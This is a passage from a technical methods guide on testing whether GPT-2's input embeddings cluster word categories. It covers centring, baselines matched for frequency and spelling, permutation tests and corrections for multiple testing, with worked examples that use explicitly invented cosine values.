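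Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but token frequency still affects it. Column 138, vector length and position along the mean direction are all related to frequency and to one another, but none duplicates another. Deleting one column therefore can't remove the effect of frequency.

After the mean direction, the next two directions in the table separate the tokens into two clumps, those that begin with a space and those that don't. Tokens with a space also have shorter vectors, because the line between the clumps runs partly along the mean direction. " dog" and " cat" are in the same clump, while " dog" and "cat" are not, which gives the first pair a higher cosine similarity for reasons unrelated to meaning. The comparison tokens for a category should therefore resemble its members in frequency and written form.

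The table also contains tokens that are close for no apparent reason. Some pairs are nearly parallel but differ in length, and one of the longer vectors, "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", occurs in many such pairs. It comes from the code of shopping pages. These tokens were probably common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary but rare in GPT-2's training text. Many of the 141 "glitch tokens" researchers have listed for GPT-2 never occur in the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. With so few examples, training did little to move these tokens apart, so a cosine close to 1 between two of them is not evidence that they have similar meanings.

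### The same problem in later layers

Vectors are anisotropic when they are spread unevenly over directions. Most research on anisotropy in GPT-2 concerns contextual representations. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) drew random words from sentences and measured the cosine similarity between their vectors at each layer. In GPT-2 small, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to nearly 1 in the last layer, layer 12.

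Ethayarajh also showed that a raw cosine can be misleading in such a layer. If a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, the word seems to change very little with context. But if any two random words have a cosine of 0.99, the vectors for that one word are less alike than those of unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average cosine for random pairs from every result in that layer. The similarity gap in this reference makes the same correction for a category of tokens.

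Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few dimensions produce most of the cosine similarity between random tokens in GPT-2's last layer. The high similarity had first seemed to show that the layers squeezed all the vectors into a narrow cone. A cosine is a sum with one term for each of the 768 dimensions, so the researchers could calculate each dimension's contribution to the average over random pairs. The average was 0.885, of which a single dimension supplied 76% and three supplied 97%. Setting these "rogue dimensions" to zero barely changed GPT-2's predictions, so most of what the cosine measured in that layer mattered little to the model.

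In GPT-2's input layer, the three dimensions that contributed most to the average cosine supplied only about 5% each. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top five dimensions and recomputed the cosines, the new values accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the old ones, compared with 23% in the last layer. The cosine between GPT-2's token embeddings therefore reflects the whole vector, and the warning about rogue dimensions applies mainly to later layers. Cosines are less reliable in RoBERTa's input layer, where one dimension supplied 73% of the average.

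Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine similarity of 0.484 for GPT-2's input layer, well above Luisto's 0.27. The two averages aren't directly comparable because Luisto counted every token in the vocabulary once, while Timkey and van Schijndel drew tokens from Wikipedia articles, where common tokens appear repeatedly. Their vectors probably also included position vectors. A test on the embedding table needs a baseline computed from that table.

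An average cosine near zero doesn't guarantee that the vectors are evenly spread, either. In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) divided GPT-2's contextual vectors into clusters and centred each cluster. Random pairs then had cosines near zero on average, but most of the vectors still lay along one line. In the simplest case, half the vectors point left and half point right. Pairs on the same side have a cosine of 1 and pairs on opposite sides have −1, so the average over many pairs is near zero. The two clumps of GPT-2 tokens, those with a leading space and those without, could have a milder form of this problem. After centring, the clumps lie on different sides of the centre, so pairs within a clump would have cosines above zero and mixed pairs below zero, while the overall average stayed near zero.

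Later work showed that strong anisotropy is not a general property of language models. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, tested 38 models on Wikipedia text and found it only in GPT-2 small and medium. In the last layer, the average cosine between tokens of the same text was 0.90 in small and 0.75 in medium, but 0.30 in large and 0.28 in XL. Su and Collier call the larger models isotropic, although an average of 0.30 is still well above zero. They did not determine why the two smaller models differ. Their result covers only the last layer, and in many models the middle layers scored differently.

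*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six more recent models and found about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as in the next most anisotropic one. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged each GPT-2 token's vectors over many contexts. In the early and middle layers, these averages were typically 0.8 times as far from their common centre as the centre was from zero, and in the last layer only 0.3 times. If each token's own part, its offset from the centre, is at right angles to the centre, these ratios imply average cosines of about 1/(1 + 0.8²) = 0.61 and 1/(1 + 0.3²) = 0.92, close to what Ethayarajh found seven years earlier. Working backwards from Luisto's average cosine of 0.27 for the embedding table gives a ratio of about 1.6, so a token's own part is larger than the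 shared part there, but much smaller in the last layer.

### Centring and stronger corrections

Centring, the mildest correction, removes what all tokens have in common and keeps the differences between them. It changes the similarity gap less than it changes the cosines themselves, because subtracting the comparison tokens' average already cancels most of the shared part. For example, if animal tokens have an average cosine of 0.45 and comparison tokens 0.40, the approximate formula gives centred values of 0.247 and 0.178, so the gap grows from 0.05 to about 0.07. This holds only if both groups lie equally close to the mean direction. If the comparison tokens are rarer, the raw and centred gaps may differ considerably, and a researcher should report both.

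Centring does not remove the effect of frequency, and may even make it easier to see. The attention-weight study used the dot product of a token's embedding with GPT-2's final bias to measure how probable the token is before the model has read any text. Scaling all embeddings to length 1 without centring left this measure almost unrelated to its original values, but the relation stayed strong when the embeddings were centred first. Two common tokens can therefore still look alike under centred cosine similarity because both are common.

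A stronger method, "all-but-the-top" (Mu and Viswanath, 2018), centres the vectors and then removes the few directions along which they vary most. Their rule of thumb is to remove one direction for every hundred dimensions, or seven for GPT-2 small. In its embedding table, the first directions removed would probably capture the difference between tokens with and without a leading space, along with part of the effect of token frequency. Removing them is useful for comparing " dog" with "cat".

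A strong direction may also carry meaning. If the strongest patterns separate broad categories, as in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory, removing the top directions could erase the category being tested. Rajaee and Pilehvar found a grammatical example in contextual representations. In GPT-2, two uses of a verb in the same tense but with different meanings were closer (an average distance of 48.2) than two uses with the same meaning in different tenses (50.9). After they removed the top directions of each cluster, the distances were practically equal, at 9.5, so the removed directions had contained information about tense. Removing them helps a study of meaning, but it would destroy the evidence in a study of whether past-tense verbs form a group.

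Their method improved GPT-2's correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity. On one standard test, it rose from 0.25 to 0.56 when they removed directions from all the vectors together, and to 0.62 when they did so cluster by cluster. But the cluster-by-cluster version is unsuitable for testing categories. If all the months were in one cluster, centring that cluster would subtract what the months have in common, and their average cosine would drop to about zero or below, however similar they had been before.

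Standardising subtracts each column's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that all 768 columns vary equally. Timkey and van Schijndel compared this with centring alone, with all-but-the-top and with replacing each number by its rank within the vector. They tested the methods against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs, averaging each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising gave the most consistent improvement across layers and models. Centring alone also helped in most cases, but not in GPT-2's last layer, because subtracting the average doesn't reduce the rogue dimensions' large variance. Using ranks helped in every case, though often less than standardising.

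These results don't show which method is best for the embedding table, which has no comparable rogue dimensions. Standardising the table would reduce the influence of column 138, and so of frequency, but it would enlarge the columns that hardly vary between tokens. Those are mostly the columns used for position, and much of what they contain about tokens may be noise. Standardising would also weaken any category that depends on a few columns with large variation. Centring is therefore safer for the main test. All-but-the-top and standardising are more useful as checks. If a category's similarity gap appears or disappears after one of them, the researcher has to find out which directions or columns are responsible.

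## Choosing the category words and the comparison tokens

The similarity gap depends on both the category's tokens and the comparison tokens, so it's safest to write down the selection rules before choosing the tokens and apply the same rules to both lists.

### Where the category list comes from

The category words should come from a source that doesn't depend on the model. A list of "animals" taken from the nearest neighbours of " dog" will form a cluster because the words were chosen for their closeness to " dog". For the months, a calendar is enough. For larger categories, psychologists have published lists of items that people rated as good or poor members. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combines such lists from 1970s studies into a set of 1,049 items in 34 categories.

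WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, is another source. It links each noun to more general ones, so that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. A researcher can therefore take every noun below "animal". The resulting list needs checking. *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* (2023), which took types of everyday things from WordNet, warns that the first meaning WordNet lists for a word is sometimes not the intended one. The paper's types of shoe also include "oxford", a word that most texts use for a city or a university.

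Categories can also overlap. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) used THINGS, a database of objects, and dropped categories contained in larger ones, objects that belonged to several categories, and categories with fewer than ten objects. That left 18 of 27 categories, with 1,112 objects. Overlaps also distort the baseline. If " chicken" is on the animal list and " duck" is among the comparison foods, the pair counts as "different categories" even though both words name animals.

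Language models can suggest members too. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5 to propose people and organisations, and kept only those found in Wikidata, a public database of facts. This check removes invented names, but the list may still favour names that language models produce easily.

### One token and one spelling for each word

Each word on the list should be a single token. The form with a leading space is the best choice because it is the usual form in running text and more words are single tokens that way. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) gives the example of "dignity" in GPT-4, which is one token with a leading space but three ("d", "ign" and "ity") without it.

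Nava and Wyart (2026) automated such rules in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They started with WordNet nouns that occur in Wikipedia, left out digits, hyphenated words and phrases, and looked for each remaining noun among the 256,128 tokens of Google's Gemma 2B. When several tokens matched, they chose the one with a leading space and preferred lower case to all capitals. This left 17,566 nouns. Fewer would remain for GPT-2, whose vocabulary is a fifth as large. Months and first names need a different rule for capitals, because ordinary text has " June" and hardly ever " june".

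*Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) counts up to six forms of one word in a vocabulary: "the", "The" and "THE", each with and without a space. Six forms of "dog" on an animal list would add 15 pairs that compare the word with itself.

Averaging the forms into one vector isn't a good solution either, because their embeddings are less alike than their spellings suggest. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, trained GPT-2-style models in which every token had an exact copy, and chose at random which of the two to use each time. The embeddings of a token and its copy had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, and more for frequent tokens. In a model with the normal vocabulary, tokens that differed only in a space, a capital or a plural "s" averaged about 0.4. Merging such tokens made the model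 predict text worse, as if it had trained on 5–10% less data. One reason is that "he" without a space is often part of a longer word, such as "breathe", while " he" is a pronoun. Since plurals behave like the other variants, a list should contain " dog" or " dogs", but not both.

### Spelling variants among the nearest neighbours

A cosine of 0.4 can be enough to rank a word's other spellings above every other token. *Kronecker Embeddings*, by Rohan Shravan, examines the input embeddings of six models: SmolLM2-135M, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B). Shravan chose 20 words in four families. Three families were built on "run", "compute" and "magnet", and the fourth contained words ending in "-tion", such as "nation" and "station".

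Shravan centred the embedding table, then computed each word's cosine similarity with every token and took the five nearest neighbours. He counted a neighbour as the same word if the two matched after ignoring spaces, surrounding punctuation and capitalisation. By this rule, " Run" and ".run" are both variants of "run", but "runs" is a different word.

For the "run" and "-tion" families, 68% of the neighbours were variants of the word itself, compared with almost none in tables of random numbers. All five neighbours of "run" in DeepSeek-V3-Base and in Llama-3.2-1B were variants, so "runs", "running", "runner" and "ran" didn't appear. Across all four families, 46% of the neighbours were variants, ranging from 35% in DeepSeek-V3-Base to 55% in Gemma-3-1B. Both tied and untied models showed this pattern.

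The result is a good reason to remove variants before looking for categories, but it isn't evidence against categories. If a word has six forms, the other five can fill its list of five neighbours, and " cat" could still be the sixth neighbour of " dog". The score also counts every different word the same way, whether or not it is related. The 20 words are a small, hand-picked sample, and the families test whether words that share a root or ending are close, not whether words for animals or months are.

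GPT-2 was not among the six models, but Shravan applied a similar test to a 124-million-parameter model of GPT-2's design, which he had trained on 2.5 billion tokens for another experiment. Only about 10% of the ten nearest neighbours were variants. The list for "nation" began with two variants, then "world" and "population", and also included "regime" and "child". Part of the difference comes from the longer list, since one variant in ten neighbours could mean one in the first five, or 20%. That would still be well below the 36% for SmolLM2-135M, a model of about the same size trained on 800 times as much text. Variants may therefore move closer together with more training, which would fit Schäfer and colleagues' finding that frequent copies are more alike. The two tests used different words, so this comparison is only suggestive.

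### Words that the tokenizer splits

Many words in a category are split into several tokens, and the usual remedy is to average those tokens' vectors. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, compared averaging with other methods for BERT and similar models, and found that averaging generally agreed best with a WordNet measure of similarity. They also found that pairs of split words usually had higher cosines than pairs of whole words, even though both groups had the same distribution of WordNet similarities.

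A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose all pieces have vectors of the same length, and any two different pieces have a cosine of c. If two words consist of two pieces each and share none, the cosine between their averages is

4c / (2 + 2c)

With GPT-2 small's average of c = 0.27, the result is 0.43. Averaging partly cancels what is particular to each piece but keeps the direction that all tokens share, so the averages are more alike than the pieces were. If the two words have one piece in common, the cosine becomes

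(1 + 3c) / (2 + 2c)

or 0.71. Centring makes c about 0, which removes the first effect but not the second: unrelated split words then have a cosine of about 0, while those with a common piece still have 0.5.

Shared pieces affected Shravan's test too. Several of the "magnet" words begin with the piece " magnet", and the "compute" words have the same problem to a lesser degree. The published averages imply that about 76% of the neighbours in these two families counted as different words, against 32% in the other two. Much of this gap is probably an artefact, because the average of the pieces in "magnetized" lies close to " magnet", which is one of those pieces, and the score counts " magnet" as a different word. Spelling alone could produce a cluster in the same way in a category such as fish or berries, where many names end in "fish" or "berry".

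Dropping split words avoids all this but leaves a list of common words. Among the single-meaning nouns in Garí Soler and colleagues' data, those in pairs of whole words typically occurred about 5,600 times per billion words, and those in pairs of split words about 35 times. An animal list restricted to single tokens keeps dogs and horses but loses many species that people seldom write about. Dropping split words is still the better choice for the main test, provided that the researcher reports how many words were dropped and limits the conclusion to common animals. A second test can include split words by averaging the vectors of their pieces, with comparison words that split into the same number of pieces and no pairs in which both words contain the same piece.

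### Ambiguous words

All twelve months are single tokens with a leading space in GPT-2, but some have other uses. " May" is also a surname and can begin a question, " March" can refer to a protest, and " April" and " June" are also first names. Capitalization removes some of this ambiguity, because the verb in "it may rain" has a separate token, " may". The remaining ambiguity could still lower the cosine similarities between " May" and the other months.

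Twelve months form 66 pairs, and 11 of those contain " May". If those 11 pairs scored 0.10 lower than the rest, the average over all pairs would drop by only about 0.017. Leaving out both " May" and " March" leaves ten months and 45 pairs. In a category this small, it is best to keep every member in the main test and repeat the test without the ambiguous ones.

A longer list needs a general rule. Nava and Wyart gave each word a score for each of its meanings:

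score = uses of the word with this meaning / uses of the word with any meaning

If a collection of labelled text uses "bass" twice for the fish and eight times for a musical term, the word's score for the fish is 0.2. For each WordNet concept, they kept the word with the highest score, which reduced their 17,566 nouns to 11,735. This picks the clearest word for a concept, but that word may still usually mean something else. A minimum score, say 0.8, would be stricter. WordNet also leaves out some uses, such as "may" as an auxiliary verb.

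Any rule that excludes ambiguous words from the category has to apply to the comparison words as well. Ambiguous words appear in mixed contexts, so their embeddings may be less similar to those of other words in general. If so, a category of unambiguous words would show higher similarity than an ambiguous baseline even if its members had no special connection.

### Five possible baselines

Each comparison pair should join a member of the category to a token outside it, because two outside tokens can share another category. If the comparison tokens for the months included " Monday" and " Friday", for example, pairing them with each other would raise the baseline because both are days.

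**Random tokens from the vocabulary** are the easiest to draw. Comparing months with them tests whether months are closer to one another than to an arbitrary row of the embedding table. Almost any set of ordinary words would probably pass this test, because the table also contains many tokens that aren't ordinary words. Of Grindrod and Grindrod's 200 RoBERTa clusters, 59 consisted entirely of symbols and parts of words. This baseline therefore mainly checks that the calculation works.

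**Random whole words** remove the symbols and fragments, so the test compares how close months are to one another with how close they are to other words. A leading space isn't enough to identify a whole word, since " magnet" also begins "magnetized", so the comparison words should at least appear in a dictionary. Nava and Wyart's main control is of this type. They randomly reassigned the vectors among all the words that had passed their filters, which kept the vectors but broke their connection to the words' meanings. They also shuffled the vectors among only the 15 words of one WordNet tree. This tests the arrangement inside a category, but it can't test the average cosine similarity over all the category's pairs, because that average stays the same when its members swap vectors.

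**Words from other categories** have passed through the same selection as the category itself. Comparing the category with them tests whether the model's embeddings separate it from others on the list. The difficulty of the test depends on which other categories are used. The categories that *On the Tip of the Tongue* kept, such as clothing, furniture, tools and vehicles, suit a test of animals because they also consist of concrete objects. They would be a poor choice for testing months, because their words are lower-case common nouns and month names are capitalized.

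**Matched words** resemble the category's members in frequency, capitals, leading space and part of speech. Comparing months with them tests whether months are closer together than expected from their written form, grammar and frequency. A match for " June" might be " London" or " Google". It's better to match each word separately than to use one broad frequency range. Garí Soler and colleagues used a range in which the most common word was about 30 times as frequent as the rarest. Even within that range, the single-meaning nouns in whole-word pairs were typically four times as common as those in split-word pairs. For GPT-2, it's better to count the token itself in OpenWebText than to use a general list of word frequencies, which may count "May" and "may" together.

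**Words on the same topic but of another kind** test whether the category words cluster by more than topic. For animals, these could be " leash", " barn" and " zoo", and for months, " Monday", " calendar" and " winter". This is the most demanding of the five baselines and the hardest to construct. Nava and Wyart found that the closer two nouns are in WordNet, the more often they occur within 16 words of each other in Wikipedia. Words of the same kind therefore tend to share a topic, so no list can completely separate kind from topic.

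### Months against each baseline

Months are a useful test case because, besides being months, they are all capitalised, singular and frequent. The table below shows what could happen to their gap if the 66 month pairs had an average cosine of 0.60. All the numbers are invented except 0.27, which is Luisto's measured average for random pairs in GPT-2 small. It is used here as a substitute for the average over pairs of a month and a random token.

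| Comparison tokens | Baseline | Similarity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens from the vocabulary | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Random whole words | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Words from other categories | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Matched words, such as " London" and " Google" | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Days of the week | 0.52 | 0.08 |

In this example, the months' vectors stay the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.15 when the comparison words are common, capitalised names. More than half of the original gap would then come from capitalisation, grammar and frequency, which months share with the names of cities and companies.

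" Monday" has the same written form as " June", and both occur in dates, so the days are a good control for topic. But days and months are also both periods of time. The 0.08 gap measured against the days is therefore relevant to whether GPT-2's embeddings group months specifically. If the question is whether they group words for time, the days belong inside the category, and using them as the baseline removes some of the similarity the test should detect.

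Stricter matching isn't always better. If we also required the comparison words to appear between "in early" and a year, hardly any words except months and seasons would qualify, and the gap might disappear. Training forms categories through contexts like these, so matching all of them would remove the effect along with the confounds. Frequency, capitals and part of speech are reasonable to match because people don't use them to decide what a month is. Since the choice is partly subjective, a study should report the gap for at least the random whole words, the matched words and the words on the same topic, to show how much of the gap each control removes.

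### Confounds and controls

| Confound | Control | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing words that already look close | Take the list from an outside source and fix it in advance | Errors and gaps in the source |
| Several spellings of one word | Keep one form of each word | Differences in how often each word takes that form |
| Leading spaces and capitals | Use the same written form in both lists | Capitals also mark names, so they are related to meaning |
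| Shared pieces in split words | Use single tokens only | The result applies mainly to common words |
| Several meanings | Apply one rule to both lists, and repeat the test without ambiguous words | How often GPT-2's training text used each meaning |
| Frequency | Match each word by its count in OpenWebText | Differences between OpenWebText and GPT-2's real training text |
| Grammar | Match part of speech and singular or plural | Finer patterns, such as months following "in" and preceding years |
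| Shared topic | Compare with words on the same topic but of another kind | Kind and topic overlap in ordinary text |
| The direction common to all tokens | Report raw and centred gaps | Frequency still affects centred vectors |

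## Measuring the similarity gap and testing it against chance

A category as small as the months can show a positive similarity gap by luck, because a few unusual tokens are enough to shift the average. A permutation test measures how often chance alone would give a gap as large, by moving the category labels to other tokens at random. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the category list and the comparison list, and sort their tokens into matched blocks. One block might hold " June" and a few other capitalised nouns of similar frequency.
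2. Subtract the average of all 50,257 token embeddings from each embedding (skip this for the raw version), then scale every embedding to length 1.
3. Average the cosines over all pairs within the category.
4. Average the cosines between category tokens and comparison tokens, and subtract this baseline to get the gap.
5. Shuffle the labels "category" and "comparison" within each block and compute the gap again. Repeat this many times.
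6. Count the shuffled gaps that are at least as large as the real one, and convert the count into a p-value.
7. Adjust the p-values for the number of categories tested.

In pseudocode, steps 2 to 6 are:

```
E = E - average row of E          # omit for the raw version
U = each row of E divided by its length
S = all cosines between the chosen rows of U

gap(C, D):
    within   = average of S[i,j] over pairs i < j in C
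    baseline = average of S[i,j] over i in C and j in D
    return within - baseline

observed = gap(category, comparison)
b = 0
repeat m times:
    shuffle the labels within each matched block
    if gap(new category, new comparison) >= observed:
        b = b + 1
p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)
```

The program computes the cosines only once. Each shuffle changes only which cosines the program averages, so 10,000 shuffles of a few dozen tokens take seconds.

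### Within-category similarity and the gap

Let u₁, …, uₙ be the embeddings of a category's n tokens, each scaled to length 1. Their dot products are then cosines, and the within-category similarity is

W = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ uᵢ · uⱼ, summed over all pairs with i < j

There is a shortcut that avoids the pairs. Let R be the length of the average of the n unit vectors. R is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. The sum of the vectors has length nR, and multiplying out its square gives each vector's product with itself, which is 1, plus every pair twice:

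n²R² = n + n(n − 1)W

Solving for W gives

W = (nR² − 1)/(n − 1)

*Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (Ehara, 2026) uses R to measure how widely a word's contextual representations spread. W is safer for comparing categories because R depends on the number of tokens, n. If all the tokens are at right angles to one another, W is 0 for any n, but R is 1/√n, which is 0.50 for four tokens and 0.29 for twelve.

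The baseline can also be computed with a shortcut, by taking the dot product of the average of the category's unit vectors and the average of the comparison tokens' unit vectors. The similarity gap is W minus this baseline.

### A standardised effect size

A gap of 0.10 means more in a model whose cosines vary little than in one whose cosines vary a lot. To compare models, we can divide the gap by the standard deviation σ of the cosines between random tokens:

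effect size = gap / σ

Luisto's values for σ were 0.047 in GPT-2 medium and 0.091 in RoBERTa-large, so a gap of 0.10 is 2.1σ in the first model and 1.1σ in the second.

Research on bias in word embeddings uses a different effect size. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, with two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word's score is its average cosine similarity with the pleasant words minus its average with the unpleasant ones. The effect size is the flowers' average score minus the insects', divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. For flowers and insects in GloVe, it was 1.50.

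This number can't exceed 2. It measures how cleanly two sets separate rather than how far apart they are, so two sets with a tiny but perfectly consistent difference score close to 2. Dividing by σ is more informative for a category's similarity gap.

### Why the pairs are not independent

The twelve months form 66 pairs, but the cosines of these pairs are not independent, because each month's embedding appears in 11 of them. If the embedding of " May" is unusual because of its other meanings, all 11 of its cosines drop. An ordinary t-test comparing the 66 cosines with the baseline cosines would wrongly treat them as independent observations.

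To see how much this matters, suppose that each cosine is an overall average plus a contribution from each of its two tokens plus noise specific to the pair. Let the tokens' contributions have standard deviation τ and the pair noise s. The average over all pairs then has variance

4τ²/n + 2s²/(n(n − 1))

whereas a t-test that takes the pairs as independent estimates

2(2τ² + s²)/(n(n − 1))

With invented values of τ = 0.03 and s = 0.04, the true standard error for twelve tokens is 0.018, but the t-test gives 0.007. A gap of 0.04 would therefore look like 5.6 standard errors when it is about 2.2, and fewer once uncertainty in the baseline is included. If all the variation came from the tokens, the t-test's standard error would be too small by a factor of √11, or about 3.3.

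Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, criticise bias tests that average cosines first and then treat the averages as single observations. They report that simulated data without any bias easily gave results similar to the published ones. They also object to short word lists and missing control words. For example, one measure of religious bias gave an average cosine of about 0.14 between religious words and stereotypes, but the study included no neutral words for comparison, so readers could not tell whether 0.14 was high. They propose a hierarchical Bayesian model that estimates associations for individual words as well as for whole lists. Its uncertainty intervals were fairly wide.

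A permutation test handles the shared vectors more simply. Each shuffle moves whole tokens between the groups, so all the cosines involving " May" move with that token.

A rough measure of uncertainty is useful alongside the p-value. The usual bootstrap, which draws tokens with replacement, works badly here because it can draw " June" twice and add a pair with a cosine of exactly 1. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) instead recomputed its scores on 1,000 random subsets, each containing 80% of the words drawn without replacement, and rescaled the spread to the full sample size. For a small category, leaving out one token at a time shows whether the result depends on a single word.

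### Shuffling only among matched words

If the category's tokens are more frequent than the comparison tokens, shuffling all the labels freely can make a gap that comes entirely from frequency appear significant, because the shuffled categories mix common and rare tokens. Shuffling labels only within blocks of tokens with similar frequency, written form and part of speech gives every shuffled category nearly the same mix of these properties as the real one.

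Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) give a reason to match on both frequency and part of speech in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*. They trained word2vec on Wikipedia text tagged by part of speech and reduced the number of dimensions. Verbs and adjectives kept their similarities better when each part of speech had its own set of directions than when all words shared one set. Nouns needed more dimensions than verbs, but only among frequent words. So the effect of part of speech depends on frequency, at least in word2vec, and matching on only one of them could miss this.

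Restricting the shuffles reduces the number available. With twelve months and twelve comparison words, there are 2,704,156 ways to choose which twelve tokens count as months. If each month can swap only with its own match, there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002, which is small enough for most purposes. With four matches per month, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, ways.

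Shuffling labels only among matched words can also leave other differences between the words uncontrolled. Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether vision models trained only on images place pictures of related words close together. They used 384 nouns in six equal categories, such as animals, foods and plants, and shuffled the labels 2,000 times among words of similar length. For each noun, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours belonged to its category. The share expected by chance was 16.4%. An untrained network reached 18.3% (p = 0.039), although it could not have learned what any word meant. The excess may come from how the words look or from luck, since the p-values were not corrected for the number of tests. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore compared the trained models with the untrained one as well as with chance.

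Sham categories are a better control than an untrained GPT-2. The untrained model's embedding table contains only random numbers, with no trace of spelling or frequency, so it could reveal an error in the program but not a poor match. To use sham categories, a researcher can draw 100 random sets of twelve capitalised, frequent words, match each set in the same way as the months, and run the test on all of them. About five sets should have a p-value of 0.05 or less. If twenty do, the matching has missed a property that affects similarity.

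### From shuffles to a p-value

Let b be the number of shuffled gaps that are at least as large as the observed one, out of m shuffles. The obvious p-value is b/m. *Statistically significant detection of semantic shifts using contextual word embeddings* (2021) defines it in this way for changes in a word's meaning over time. But b/m can be zero, and a true permutation p-value never is, because the real labelling is itself one of the possible ones. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend

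p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

The difference matters most when m is small. They show that with 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, using b/m rejects a true null hypothesis in 2 out of 21 cases, or 9.5%, nearly twice the intended rate. It also matters when there are many tests. With 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and those p-values would still be zero after correcting for multiple testing.

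If the number of possible labellings is small, it's better to test them all. The p-value is then the share of labellings, including the real one, whose gap is at least as large as the observed gap. WEAT's published formula counts only labellings with a strictly larger value, so it gives a p-value of zero whenever the real labelling has the largest value.

The p-value comes from shuffling which tokens carry the category's name, while GPT-2's embedding table stays fixed. As Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out for WEAT, the "subjects" are words, not people. A p-value of 0.001 for the months means that few other labellings of the same tokens give such a large gap. It doesn't mean that a second GPT-2 trained from different starting values would probably show the same gap, and testing that would require training one.

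A large p-value isn't evidence that the category has no effect. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) makes this point about WEAT, which can confirm that a model contains a stereotype but can't prove that it contains none. With a small category, the test may lack the power to detect a real gap.

### Testing many categories

If we test 18 categories at a threshold of 0.05 and none of them has a real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%, if the tests are independent. Holm's method limits this chance to at most 5%, even when the tests depend on one another, as they do when several categories use the same comparison words. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/18 = 0.0028, the next with 0.05/17, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

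The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It finds the largest rank i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/18 and accepts the first i categories. This limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted categories to 5%, which suits a survey of hundreds of categories. Holm's method is better for a handful of categories chosen in advance.

Either way, m has to be large enough for a p-value to meet Holm's first threshold. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a test of 18 categories needs at least 359 shuffles, and 10,000 are plenty. The researcher should also decide beforehand which version is the main test, for example centred cosines with matched words, because trying raw and centred cosines against five baselines gives every category ten chances of a significant result.

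### A worked example with four months and four animals

All the cosines in this table are invented.

| | June | July | October | March | dog | cat | horse | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **June** | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| **July** | 0.70 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| **October** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
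| **March** | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| **dog** | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| **cat** | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| **horse** | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.40 |
| **bird** | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1 |

The cosine similarities of the six pairs of months add up to 3.60 and average 0.60. Those of the six pairs of animals add up to 2.70 and average 0.45. The 16 pairs of a month and an animal add up to 4.80 and average 0.30. Subtracting this last average from the other two gives a gap of 0.30 for the months and 0.15 for the animals. Dividing the gaps by GPT-2 small's σ of 0.054 gives effect sizes of 5.6 and 2.8.

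The shortcut also gives 0.60 for the months: R² = (1 + 3 × 0.60)/4 = 0.70, so R is 0.84, and (4 × 0.70 − 1)/3 = 0.60. Leaving out one month at a time gives averages between 0.58 (without " June") and 0.63 (without " March"), so the result doesn't depend on any single month.

To test both categories at once, take the average of the two within-category similarities, 0.525, and subtract the between-category average. The combined gap is 0.225. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tokens, but choosing the four months and choosing the four animals produce the same two groups, so only 35 different splits remain:

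| Split | Number of splits | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|
| Months in one group, animals in the other | 1 | 0.225 |
| One month has changed places with one animal | 16 | 0.006 to 0.062 |
| Two months and two animals in each group | 18 | −0.058 to −0.014 |

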